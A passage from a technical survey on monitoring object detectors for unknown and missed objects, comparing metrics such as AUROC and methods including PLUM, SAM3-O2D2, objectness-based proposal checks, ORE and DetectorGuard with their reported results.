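Suppose a set of images contains 100 unknown objects and the detector reports 5 of them under a known label. A monitor that flags all 5 and no correct detections has an AUROC of 100%, even though the other 95 objects trigger no warning. The AUROC leaves out missed objects because they have no box and therefore no score.

To measure this, Montoya and colleagues removed the known objects from the benchmark and compared the remaining detections with the labelled unknown objects. They also grouped the images by similarity to the training classes. For the PASCAL VOC detector, the "near" images show objects such as zebras, bears and beds, which resemble horses, dogs and couches, and the "far" images show other things. The photographs for the BDD100K detector form the "farther" group because most of them look nothing like road scenes.

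Each labelled unknown object has one of three outcomes: the detector covers it and the monitor flags the box, the detector covers it and the monitor accepts the known label, or the detector does not cover it. The table gives the results for an ordinary Faster R-CNN on the COCO images. GEN is an entropy-like score computed from the class probabilities, and LaRD measures how unusual a hidden layer's activations are. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

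| Images and score | AUROC | Flagged | Accepted as known | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, GEN | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| Far, GEN | 84.5% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Farther, GEN | 78.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| Near, LaRD | 73.8% | 4.3% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Far, LaRD | 68.6% | 3.1% | 17.5% | 79.4% |
| Farther, LaRD | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |

Unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class are easier to locate but also easier to confuse with that class. The detector's boxes covered about 40% of these objects and about 20% of those less similar to the known classes. For example, a zebra often gets a box that is mistaken for a correct horse detection, while a toaster may get no box.

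On the farther images, LaRD's AUROC was 96.6%, but it flagged only 4.2% of the unknown objects. No score could have flagged many more, because the detector's boxes covered only about 5% of these objects. On the Open Images part of the farther group, LaRD's AUROC was 97.7% and it flagged 3.4%. Training the detector with VOS raised the best result in this group to only 6.3%.

A method can have a higher AUROC without flagging more of the unknown objects. On the near COCO images, VOS reached an AUROC of 90.0%, compared with 86.5% for energy on the ordinary detector, but it flagged 24.6% of the unknown objects, compared with 24.8%.

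Across all the detectors and scores in the study, AUROC correlated moderately with the share of unknown objects flagged, because a better score flags more of the objects that the detector has covered with a box. But AUROC did not correlate with the share of flagged boxes that cover a labelled unknown object. For LaRD on the farther COCO images, only 21% of flagged boxes covered one. The other flags may still mark wrong labels, such as a "car" label on a patch of sand beside a camel that the detector ignored. Some probably cover unknown objects that nobody labelled.

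Comparing the near and far groups is more reliable than comparing either with the farther group, because the near and far images went through the same detector. The farther images went through a driving detector with different training data, classes and confidence threshold, so the low figure for that group reflects the detector as well as the unfamiliar objects. Lowering the driving detector's confidence threshold would give the monitor more boxes to check, but probably also produce more spurious detections on ordinary roads.

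### Training the detector to reject similar objects

If unfamiliar objects that resemble the known classes cause most of the false labels, a developer can train the detector to treat them as background. Wu and colleagues did this with about 2,000 images from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, using categories that were similar to the known classes but not among them. They trained the detector for 20 more rounds with a loss that penalised any detection in these images.

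For Faster R-CNN, the team kept the backbone fixed, trained only the RPN and the head, and gave errors on the new images ten times the weight of ordinary errors. They also discarded every region whose most probable class was background. A standard Faster R-CNN may still report such regions. On PASCAL VOC, this rule alone raised precision from 54.4% to 69.5% but lowered recall from 69.7% to 64.6% and mAP from 40.2% to 39.1%.

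The table gives the number of detections (fewer is better) on 2,000 images of unknown objects, half of them similar to the known classes. The filter uses nearest-neighbour distance.

| Detector and training data | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| YOLOv10, PASCAL VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
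| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 |

Fine-tuning alone achieved an 84% reduction for the YOLO model on BDD100K. The 91% reduction that the paper's abstract attributes to fine-tuning includes the effect of the filter. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the reduction was 85% with fine-tuning alone and 91% with the filter added. On PASCAL VOC, it was only 48% with fine-tuning alone and 72% with the filter added, perhaps because more unknown objects resemble one of the classes in its broader set.

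Fine-tuning is most useful when a developer already knows about a particular mistake. Detectors trained on BDD100K often labeled horses as pedestrians. After fine-tuning on 100 horse images, the number of "pedestrian" detections on the remaining horse images fell from more than 1,000 to about 300. For the YOLO model, mAP on known objects fell by only about 1 percentage point.

The count in the table does not show whether a detector recognises unknown objects or ignores them, because a detector that never reported anything would score zero, the best possible score.

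Some errors remained after both fine-tuning and the filter. For example, the YOLO model classified a monkey on green grass as a "bird" and an offshore drilling platform as a "boat". Wu and colleagues suggest that the detector relies on the surroundings in such cases. A distance score on the same features may then fail to flag the object, since grass around a bird and sea around a boat are both familiar.

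### Controlling false alarms by type of box

A single threshold for all boxes can wrongly flag some known objects, because small boxes and boxes cut off by the image border tend to have different feature distances than large, complete ones, even when they contain ordinary cars. Lee and colleagues therefore compare each box only with familiar boxes in the same group. They define eight groups by whether the box touches the border and by four size levels, divided where the square root of the box's area is 112, 224 and 448 pixels.

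Their score, called PLUM, starts with the Mahalanobis distance on the last backbone stage, adjusts it for the remaining effect of size within the group, and reverses its sign so that a high value means familiar. If $S$ is the score of a new box and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the scores of $n$ familiar reference boxes in its group, the box gets the value

$$u = \frac{1 + \#\{i : r_i \le S\}}{n+1},$$

where # counts the reference boxes that score no higher than the new one. Suppose a group has 199 reference boxes and 5 of them score no higher than the new box. Then $u = 6/200 = 0.03$, and a monitor with a limit of 5% flags it.

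If a known object's score comes from the same process as the reference boxes' scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. Ten of those ranks give a value of 0.05 or less, so the limit keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. This holds for any score, whatever the shape of its distribution, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new box with a reference box would not change the probabilities.

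PLUM takes its reference boxes from training images, which the detector may fit more closely than new ones, so the condition may not hold exactly. The bound held only approximately. With one threshold for all boxes, false-alarm rates ranged across the groups from 0.05% to 20.1% on PASCAL VOC and from 0% to 36.6% on BDD100K. PLUM narrowed these ranges to 0.8–7.5% and 2.6–5.8%. With grouping by size alone, one group on BDD100K still had false alarms on 36.2% of its known boxes.

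Grouping also improved the detection of unknown objects. It raised the average AUROC of the same backbone distance from 74.2% to 93.0% on PASCAL VOC, but only from 94.4% to 96.3% on BDD100K. At the 5% limit, PLUM flagged 56% of the COCO errors and 71% of the Open Images errors for PASCAL VOC, and 76% and 86%, respectively, for BDD100K.

The results were weaker for some types of box. On PASCAL VOC with COCO, the AUROC was 84.8% for the smallest boxes away from the border, compared with 94.2% for boxes between 224 and 448 pixels. For boxes of that larger size that touched the border, the AUROC fell to 88.6%, perhaps because a partly visible object provides less evidence. Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, and PLUM gave that detection a value of only 0.002. However, PLUM accepted a zebra that looked more like a horse.

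The bound applies per known box, not per image. The BDD100K test set has 10,000 images, so its 206,339 detections average about 21 per image. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm per image, even if there were no unknown objects.

### Checking the label with a second model

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) checks the detector's labels using SAM3, a large model that finds objects from a text prompt. If the detector labels a deer as a "horse", the monitor prompts SAM3 with "horse" and looks for a matching box. It accepts the detection if a SAM3 box has an IoU of at least 0.2 with the detector's box and a high enough confidence. Otherwise it flags the detection as unknown. The monitor can therefore flag the deer even if SAM3 can't recognise deer, as long as SAM3 doesn't find a horse there.

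The test used Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, and the first 400 images of each collection, or 200 for BDD100K. For PASCAL VOC, FPR95 was 6.6% on COCO and 16.5% on Open Images. For BDD100K, it was 4.6% on COCO and 5.0% on Open Images. These are not directly comparable with the Faster R-CNN results above, because the detector and the number of images differ. The method needs only boxes and labels, so a developer could attach it to Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN would make different errors.

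Randomly shifting the edges of the detector's boxes hardly changed the result. The AUROC was lower for small objects (90.8%) than for large ones (98.3%), and lower in dim light (94.9%) than in brighter light (98.2%). If SAM3 misses a small pedestrian that the detector found, the monitor raises a false alarm on a correct box.

The low IoU limit suits the benchmark, where known and unknown objects do not share an image. On a road, the deer might stand partly in front of a real horse. SAM3 would find the horse, and the horse's box could overlap the deer's enough to confirm the wrong label. Görnhardt and colleagues chose 0.2 over 0.1 for this reason, although 0.1 gave slightly better test results.

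The extra model takes about 0.1 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor. Most of that time goes to a fixed step that SAM3 performs once per image. The rest depends on how many classes the detector reports. It reported at most one class for most of the unknown images, so a street scene with cars, people and bicycles would take slightly longer.

Because SAM3 checks the label itself, it can also catch mistakes on familiar objects. If the detector labels a cow "dog", SAM3 should find no dog. The standard test counts flagging this detection as a false alarm, because it treats every detection on a familiar image as correct, although many are wrong. Without the background rule, only 54% of the detections by Wu and colleagues' Faster R-CNN were correct on PASCAL VOC and 61% on BDD100K.

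Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections on familiar images and 80 are wrong. A monitor separates correct detections from wrong ones perfectly, giving every wrong detection a higher suspicion score, but it ranks wrong detections on familiar and unknown images in random order. To accept 95% of the familiar detections, it must accept 30 of the 80 wrong ones, or 37.5%. It will then also accept about 37.5% of the detections on unknown objects, for an FPR95 of 37.5% and an AUROC of 96%. A monitor that flagged every unknown object but none of the 80 errors would score perfectly on both metrics.

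### Results on transformer detectors

Some of these findings carry over to transformer detectors. Lee and colleagues found that in Deformable DETR, as in Faster R-CNN, backbone features separate unknown objects from known ones better than later layers do. With PASCAL VOC as the training set, PLUM had an AUROC of 92.9% on the backbone and 48.8% on the decoder, the part that produces the final predictions. Grouping boxes by size and border contact raised the backbone's AUROC by 12.5 points on PASCAL VOC but lowered it from 95.8% to 94.4% on BDD100K.

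A score that works well with one detector may work poorly with another. On the near COCO images, Montoya and colleagues found that energy had an AUROC of 86.5% with Faster R-CNN but only 68.1% with RT-DETR, where it flagged none of the unknown objects. Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the output had an AUROC of 59.8% with Faster R-CNN and 96.6% with RT-DETR.

RT-DETR also drew boxes around more of the objects that Faster R-CNN ignored. With RT-DETR trained on BDD100K, Mahalanobis distance flagged 25.0% of the unknown objects in the farther COCO images. No score flagged more than 4.2% of them on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. The 25.0% was also higher than the 22.8% flagged among the near objects for PASCAL VOC, so the tendency to ignore the least familiar objects does not hold for every detector. Still, RT-DETR left about three quarters of the farther COCO objects without a box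 for the monitor to check.

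## Using region proposals to find missed objects

The monitors described so far check boxes that the detector has reported, so they cannot flag the car behind the hedge, which has no box. One possible remedy is to treat high objectness without a detection as a warning sign, as Miller and colleagues suggested, because the classifier head may have wrongly rejected an object. This takes little extra compute, since the detector already computes an objectness score for every proposal. However, Miller and colleagues only proposed the signal as an input to warning systems and did not build such a system.

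### A procedure for unmatched proposals

The suggestion can become a monitor in five steps:

1. Keep the proposals with an objectness of at least 0.7.
2. Drop every proposal that has at least half of its area inside a reported box.
3. Group the remaining proposals that overlap each other with an IoU of at least 0.5.
4. Give each proposal the score $s = o\,(1 - p_{\text{bg}})$, where $o$ is its objectness and $p_{\text{bg}}$ the head's background probability, and rank each group by its highest score.
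5. Raise an alarm for every group whose score passes a limit.

This procedure is a construction, and nobody appears to have tested it in this form. The numbers in it are only examples.

Step 2 uses the share of the proposal's area that lies inside a detected box because filtering by IoU would keep proposals on parts of objects that the detector has already found. A 60 by 60 pixel proposal on the wheel of a car lies entirely inside the car's 300 by 150 pixel box, but their IoU is only 0.08.

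Suppose the detector runs on the road image with a confidence threshold of 0.3. It reports the open car, the pedestrian, the false horse and the false car on the shadow, but misses the bicycle and the hidden car. The table gives invented values for eight of its proposals.

| Proposal | Objectness | Share inside a reported box | Background probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open car | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Dropped in step 2 |
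| Wheel of the open car | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | Dropped in step 2 |
| Bicycle, tight box | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 | Score of 0.25 |
| Bicycle, loose box | 0.84 | 0 | 0.80 | Grouped with the tight box |
| Fence post | 0.78 | 0 | 0.90 | Score of 0.08 |
| Hidden car | 0.75 | 0 | 0.92 | Score of 0.06 |
| Mattress | 0.82 | 0 | 0.97 | Score of 0.02 |
| Patch of sky | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 | Dropped in step 1 |

With a limit of 0.05, the monitor flags both missed objects and raises one false alarm, on the fence post. With a limit of 0.10, it flags only the bicycle. It does not flag the mattress at either limit, because the head gives the mattress a background probability close to 1. A developer who wants a warning about the mattress could rank by objectness alone, which would put the mattress second, after the bicycle.

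Recovering the bicycle is weak evidence for the procedure, since lowering the confidence threshold to 0.2 would also have recovered it. The procedure is useful only if objectness adds information to the head's probabilities. In the table, objectness doesn't help with the hidden car, which ranks below the fence post with or without it. If the car had an objectness of 0.98 and the post 0.70, their scores would be 0.078 and 0.070, and the car would rank above the post.

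Step 2 also limits which misses the monitor can catch. If the detector labels a cow "dog", step 2 removes the cow's proposals because the wrong box covers the cow. The same happens when NMS keeps a badly placed box on a pedestrian, or when a missed pedestrian stands in front of a detected car. The monitor can therefore catch mainly the objects that the head assigned to background, which make up a little under 60% of the misses on COCO.

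### Objectness of the objects that the head rejected

Miller and colleagues support their suggestion by stating that the RPN had reliably identified the object in every miss they attribute to background. This result follows from how they define the category. Their algorithm attributes a miss to background only if a refined box covers the object with an IoU of at least 0.5, so an object that the RPN failed to propose could hardly have entered the category, whatever the detector or images.

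The definition slightly overstates the RPN's success because the algorithm checks the boxes after the regressor has moved them. A proposal with an IoU of 0.45 counts as a success if the regressor raises its IoU to 0.55.

The larger problem is that the algorithm ignores the objectness score. It only checks whether a suitable box is among the 1,000 proposals, which is weak evidence that the RPN found the object because the list is so long. Ren and colleagues found that the detector lost almost no accuracy when they replaced its best 1,000 proposals with 1,000 random ones. A missed pedestrian's only good proposal might have an objectness of 0.10 and rank 640th. Miller and colleagues would count the RPN as reliable in this case, but the procedure above would drop the proposal in step 1. Lowering the limit far enough to keep it would also let in the 639 proposals ranked above it, many of them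 on background.

To test the signal, a researcher could record the highest objectness among the proposals on each missed object and compare it with the objectness of unmatched proposals on background. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that objectness does not separate the two groups. The researcher should also compare regions with similar background probabilities, to see whether objectness adds information beyond the head's output. Miller and colleagues report no objectness values, so their results show that most missed objects had a box, but not that the box had higher objectness than background proposals.

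There are two reasons to doubt that it usually does. One is that the RPN is designed to propose many regions, including many that contain no object. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) explains that recall matters more than precision for proposals, because a later stage normally filters out the bad ones. Unmatched proposals are those left over after this filtering, and most of them are background that the head correctly rejected. Because wrongly rejected objects are so rare among them, even a good score would raise many false alarms.

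The other reason is that the RPN and the head use the same feature map, so a hedge that covers half a car removes evidence for both. Their outputs can still differ, since the RPN only separates objects from background while the head also assigns a class, but their errors are unlikely to be independent.

### How training limits the signal

The RPN learns objectness from labels for the known classes, so its training treats an unlabelled object as background. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues removed 10% of the labels in PASCAL VOC at random and recorded how often Faster R-CNN found the affected objects just before and just after it trained on their images. The detection rate dropped after each such step, but it still rose over the first five passes through the data because the detector kept learning about the same classes from labelled objects in other images. In one picture with a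 label only on the sofa, the detector repeatedly found two monitors and a chair, then lost them again after training on that picture.

A deer is in a worse position than those monitors, because the other images have labels only for similar animals such as horses.

The effect on the RPN itself is less clear. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) argue that the damage is small because the RPN trains on only a small random sample of negative anchors. If 20 of the road image's 20,000 anchors fit the deer and the RPN samples 128 negatives, the sample contains about 0.13 deer anchors on average, so roughly one pass in eight would train the RPN to treat the deer as background.

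Their experiments support this. When they removed 30% of the PASCAL VOC labels from the RPN's training but not the head's, the detector performed as well as before. When they removed 30% from the head's training instead, mAP fell from 81.3% to 76.8%. Leaving the affected proposals out of the head's training raised it to 79.3%, so more than half of the loss came from training the head to classify real objects as background. Missing labels hurt the head more because it trains on regions from the RPN, which are already concentrated on objects.

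This is encouraging for a monitor because it suggests that objectness can persist for objects that the head has learned to reject. But mAP is not a sensitive measure of objectness. An object needs only one proposal among hundreds, so its objectness could fall a long way before mAP changed.

Yang and colleagues found that the RPN does suffer when many labels are missing. They changed its loss so that unlabelled regions no longer count as certain background:

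$$L = \pi P + \max\{0,\; U - \pi Q\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the estimated share of all regions that hold an object. $P$ is the average penalty for low objectness on labelled objects, and $U$ is the average penalty for high objectness on unlabelled regions. $Q$ is the average penalty that labelled objects would receive if they were treated as background. Each penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the RPN gives to the label treated as correct. The first term rewards high scores on labelled objects. The second penalises high scores on unlabelled regions, after subtracting the penalty expected from unlabelled objects.

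If $\pi$ is 0.1 and labelled objects score 0.9, the subtracted amount is $0.1 \times (-\ln 0.1) = 0.23$. An average penalty of 0.30 on unlabelled regions then contributes only 0.07. Once that average falls below 0.23, the second term is zero and training stops lowering scores. The method estimates $\pi$ from the share of sampled proposals that score at least 0.5, averaged over recent images.

With half the PASCAL VOC labels missing, the new loss raised the recall of the RPN's top 500 proposals. With all labels in place, it raised the detector's mAP by only 0.2 points on PASCAL VOC and 0.3 on COCO. The gain was larger on Visual Genome, where many objects have no label and mAP over 1,600 classes rose from 17.4% to 19.9%. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the higher objectness helps find objects that the finished detector misses.

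These studies removed labels from known classes, whereas *Training-free Boost for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Confidence Aggregation* (Zheng and Liu, 2024) looked at classes without any training boxes. An open-vocabulary detector compares each region with class names, so a user can ask for a class that had no labelled boxes in training. Zheng and Liu tested one such detector, Detic, on 48 familiar COCO classes and 17 new ones. Proposals with a score above 0.1 covered 62.0% of the objects in new classes and 70.0% of all objects, at an IoU above 0.5. The gap is in the direction that the training rule predicts, though some of it may arise because the new classes are harder to find for other reasons.

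This bias matters little for the hidden car because the training images contain many labelled cars. It matters more if the monitor should also warn about deer and mattresses.

### Changing how objectness works

Since training holds objectness down on unlabelled objects, one remedy is to take the score from the boxes instead. Zheng and Liu start from the observation that proposals tend to cluster around real objects of any class. For each proposal they find the $K$ others that overlap it most, average those IoUs to get a quality score $q$, and replace the objectness $o$ with

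$$o' = \tfrac{1}{2}(o + q).$$

Suppose a proposal on the deer has an objectness of 0.15 and its three closest neighbours overlap it with IoUs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Then $q$ is 0.7 and the new score is 0.43. A lone proposal on the hedge with an objectness of 0.60 and neighbour IoUs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 gets a new score of 0.35, so the deer proposal now ranks above it. The calculation has to run before the RPN's own NMS because that step removes many of the overlapping boxes.

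The effect was small. Recall on new classes rose from 62.0% to 62.6%, and recall on all classes stayed at 70.0%. Using $q$ alone gave recall of 62.3% on new classes and 69.5% on all classes, so the original objectness still helped. The mAP on new classes rose from 27.8% to 28.2%. The full method reached 31.1%, but most of that gain came from changes to the second stage. One likely reason for the small effect is that anchors lie close together everywhere, so background patches can also produce overlapping proposals.

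Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *KL-Divergence-Based Region Proposal Network for Object Detection*, use the uncertainty of the box as objectness. Their network, KL-RPN, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of the four box offsets. For an anchor on an object, training pulls the means towards the correct offsets and the standard deviations towards zero. For a background anchor, the target is a wide Gaussian with a variance of 1/3. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the target. The objectness is then

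$$o = \frac{1}{\sigma_x \sigma_y \sigma_w \sigma_h + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all four standard deviations are 0.2, the objectness is 625. If they match the background target, it is 9.

Seo and colleagues measured how far proposals lay from the labelled boxes in 100 COCO images. With the ordinary RPN, proposals with high and low objectness had similar placement errors, whereas with KL-RPN the errors changed with the score. A high KL-RPN score therefore seems to be better evidence that a box fits than a high ordinary objectness score.

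The new objectness did not always improve the detector. The average precision of Faster R-CNN on COCO rose from 27.1% to 29.7% with VGG-16, an older backbone, but only from 35.4% to 35.6% with the stronger ResNet-101, where average precision on small objects fell from 14.7% to 14.3%. The two versions were also trained with different settings, so these changes may not be due to the new objectness.

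Scoring proposals by box uncertainty may make missed objects harder to find. Seo and colleagues want a partly hidden object to get a lower score because its edges are uncertain. This is sensible when the aim is to pick accurate boxes, but it would rank the car behind the hedge even lower. KL-RPN also trains unlabelled objects towards the wide background Gaussian, so it keeps the bias against objects like the deer. Seo and colleagues did not test KL-RPN on missed or unknown objects.

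A more direct way to remove that bias is to learn objectness from localisation alone. The network learns to predict how well a box fits an object, for example its IoU with the nearest label, and trains only on boxes near labelled objects. The deer is never used as a negative example, so training doesn't push its score down. The classification-free proposals in *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* follow this idea. However, training doesn't push down the score of a bare fence either. This is acceptable when a classifier will filter the proposals, but a monitor that warns about every unmatched proposal could raise more false alarms along with the extra recall.

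### Labelling leftover proposals as unknown objects

A developer can use leftover proposals as training examples of an "unknown" class instead of checking them at run time, as *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* does. ORE, an earlier detector introduced in *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021), also uses leftovers as unknown examples, taking the $k$ with the highest objectness from each training image.

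Two further parts help to separate the unknown class. ORE keeps a typical feature vector $p_i$ for every class and adds a loss on the distance $D$ between an object's features $f$ and each of these vectors:

$$\ell(f, p_i) = \begin{cases} D(f, p_i) & \text{if the object belongs to class } i, \\ \max\{0, \Delta - D(f, p_i)\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This pulls objects towards their own class and pushes them at least $\Delta$ away from the others. ORE also computes each detection's energy score and compares it with the energies of known and unknown objects in held-out images. It reports an object as unknown if its energy is more typical of the unknown ones.

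Joseph and colleagues trained ORE on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and treated the other 60 COCO classes as unknown. An ordinary Faster R-CNN gave a known label to 13,396 unknown objects, while ORE did so for 8,234. A detector trained with labels for the unknown objects still made 7,080 such errors. ORE's mAP on known classes was 56.3%, about the same as Faster R-CNN's 56.2%.

This improvement came from combining the RPN pseudo-labels with the energy step. Using either one alone left more than 12,000 errors, while using both left 9,011. Removing the energy step from the full system raised the count to 12,064.

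The energy step also needs information that a developer may not have. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) notes that the held-out images include labels for the unknown classes and that ORE continues to train on them. When the paper's own version of ORE skipped this extra training, its mAP on known classes was 54.0% instead of 58.5%, and it classified many known objects as unknown. ORE's results therefore depend partly on labelled examples of the objects it is supposed to discover.

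The count of wrong labels also excludes missed objects, the error that matters most here. If ORE stops labeling a zebra "horse" and assigns it to background, the count falls but the zebra goes unreported. Joseph and colleagues show pictures in which ORE labels elephants, zebras and bananas as unknown, and one in which it labels a giraffe as a horse. They do not report what share of the unknown objects it finds.

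ORE's choice of pseudo-labels also has weaknesses. It passes over unknown objects with low objectness, and it always takes the $k$ leftover proposals with the highest objectness. An image without unknown objects therefore still supplies $k$ examples, all from background or parts of known objects. Later detectors score candidates differently. OW-DETR, for example, ranks them by the strength of the backbone's activations instead of an RPN's objectness, according to the survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024).

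None of this is aimed at the hidden car. ORE might even make that error harder to notice, because it can use a car left unlabeled in its training images as an example of "unknown".

### Segmenting and classifying proposals on the road

A monitor for leftover proposals needs a better way to distinguish obstacles from patches of road. *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (Li and Košecká, 2021) uses semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Segmentation models for driving are trained on labelled road, buildings and vegetation, so the background is split into several classes instead of one class for everything unlabelled.

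Their method takes the top 1,000 proposals from Mask R-CNN, trained on the Cityscapes driving dataset. At test time it adds proposals from EdgeBoxes, an older method that finds boxes from contours in the image. It then works in two steps:

1. A small network classifies every pixel in the proposal. Pixels that it confidently assigns to a background class drop out, and the rest form the outline of a possible object.
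2. A second network pools the features inside that outline and classifies the whole object. If no known class fits well, the method marks the object as unknown.

Both networks measure uncertainty by distance. Each class $c$ has several centres $\mu_{c,k}$ in feature space with weights $w_{c,k}$, and the uncertainty of a feature vector $g$ is

$$\tau = 1 - \max_c \sum_k w_{c,k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert g - \mu_{c,k}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

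Li and Košecká set $\sigma$ to 0.1. With a single centre of weight 1, a vector at a distance of 0.05 from it has an uncertainty of 0.12, and one at a distance of 0.2 has 0.86.

A network of this kind can map unfamiliar objects onto a familiar class. To prevent this, Li and Košecká use pixels on the border between objects and background as artificial outliers and train the network to place these pixels far from every centre.

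They tested the method on real photographs of small obstacles such as boxes and toy cars (Lost & Found), photographs of animals, rocks and tyres on or near roads (Road Anomaly), and street scenes with pasted-in objects (Fishyscapes Static). The table compares it with Resynthesis++, which rebuilds the image from its segmentation and looks for places where the copy differs from the original. Each cell gives AUROC, average precision and FPR95, all computed over pixels. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of pixels on unknown objects.

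| Test images | Proposal method | Resynthesis++ |
|---|---|---|
| Lost & Found | 90.7%, 32.8%, 24.9% | 95.2%, 53.8%, 13.8% |
| Road Anomaly | 78.7%, 45.3%, 37.3% | 84.6%, 41.5%, 45.6% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 88.0%, 34.3%, 41.5% | 92.7%, 56.3%, 26.5% |

Li and Košecká describe the two methods as about equal, but Resynthesis++ is better in seven of the nine figures. An FPR95 of 24.9% means that catching 95% of obstacle pixels would also flag about a quarter of all other pixels. A vehicle might not need to catch every pixel of an obstacle, so these figures don't translate directly into false alarms per image.

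The Lost & Found result also overstates how well proposals work. Li and Košecká used only 62 of the 100 test images, those in which the obstacle was large enough. They explain that EdgeBoxes missed the obstacle in the others. A method that depends on proposals fails on those images, so excluding them removes its most predictable error from the result.

Their comparisons of components are more useful for building a monitor. When they segmented Lost & Found proposals without border training, distance-based uncertainty had an FPR95 of 30.9%, compared with 45.6% for dropout and 49.7% for entropy. Border training reduced the distance-based FPR95 to 23.4%. Segmentation features separated objects from background better than the detector's features did, with an FPR95 of 30.9% against 37.9%. The detector's features were far better for deciding whether an object was known, with an AUROC of 95.5% against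 80.3%. A detector that has never trained on labelled kinds of background may therefore lack the features needed to separate objects from background.

The method can also check boxes the detector reports. Mask R-CNN made 13 wrong detections, including animals on the road that it labelled "person" with scores above 0.95. The second network gave 12 of the 13 an uncertainty above 0.5. Li and Košecká do not say how many correct detections would also exceed 0.5, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

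This method could flag the mattress but is poorly suited to finding the hidden car. It discards any proposal with a classification uncertainty below 0.3, because such a proposal looks like a known object. If the second network recognised the car that the detector's head had rejected, the method would discard the car's proposal. To find missed cars, a developer would have to keep these low-uncertainty proposals and flag the ones that match no reported box.

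### An independent objectness map

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) is a monitor that raises an alarm where objectness is high but there is no detection. It was designed to defend against patch hiding attacks, in which an attacker puts a printed pattern on or near an object to make the detector miss it. Such an attack might fool the RPN as well as the detection head, so DetectorGuard computes objectness with a separate network.

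That network looks at the image in small pieces. In Faster R-CNN, a feature can draw on an area more than 1,000 pixels wide, so a small patch can influence most of the feature map. If each feature instead covers only $r$ pixels and neighbouring features lie $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. With a 32-pixel patch, features that cover 33 pixels and a spacing of 8 pixels, this is 8.

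DetectorGuard then works as follows:

1. The ordinary detector, which may be Faster R-CNN, reports its boxes.
2. The second network slides a window over its own feature map and scores each window for the known classes and background. Every position collects the scores of all the windows that contain it.
3. Each position keeps its highest total for any known class. It becomes 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The result is a map of where objects seem to be, without their classes.
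4. For every reported box that contains a 1, the method sets the whole area of the box to 0, since the detection accounts for the objectness there.
5. A clustering algorithm searches the remaining map. Scattered points are ignored, but a dense cluster triggers an alert.

Small features make the second network a poor classifier. Xiang and Mittal note that the best classifiers with this kind of protection lose more than 20% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark. To reduce the effect of the network's errors, they use it only to raise alerts. If it misses an object that the detector reports, DetectorGuard keeps the detection. The network can cause a false alarm only by predicting objectness on empty background, so they tune the thresholds to make that mistake rare, even if the network then misses more objects.

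Unlike the other methods in this section, DetectorGuard guarantees that, for some objects, it will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert, whatever pattern the attacker prints. Xiang and Mittal call these objects certified. The proof relies on a rule that no feature may contribute a negative score to any class, so the most an attacker can do is reduce the scores of the affected features to zero. The analysis sets those scores to zero for each permitted patch position and certifies the object if a dense cluster remains inside its true box in every case.

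The guarantee covers only objects that pass the check, and only against a single patch of limited size. The check needs the object's true box, so a developer can run it on labelled test images but not on the road. It also requires the detector to find the object in the clean image, so it can never certify the car behind the hedge, which the detector misses even without an attack. DetectorGuard might still raise an alert for that car, but the proof does not guarantee one.

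According to the paper's abstract, the defence reduces performance on clean images by less than 1% on PASCAL VOC, COCO and KITTI. This figure measures the loss in detection performance, not the share of ordinary images that trigger a false alarm. If 1% of images triggered a false alarm, a vehicle that processes 10 images per second would raise one every 10 seconds on average.

A developer could adapt the design to natural misses by keeping the separate network and dropping the protection against patches. With larger features, the network's objectness map would be more accurate, and its errors might still differ from the detector's. But step 4 would hide a missed pedestrian in front of a detected car, as the procedure for unmatched proposals does. The second network is also trained only on known classes and background, so nothing in its training would lead it to mark the mattress as an object.

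## Using backbone features when no proposal covers the object

If the RPN proposes no box for a car behind a hedge, neither the head's scores nor a monitor of unmatched proposals can flag the car, because both need a proposal. A nearby proposal might cover a third of the car, but its scores describe a region that is mostly hedge. About a fifth of the objects that Faster R-CNN missed on COCO had no proposal.

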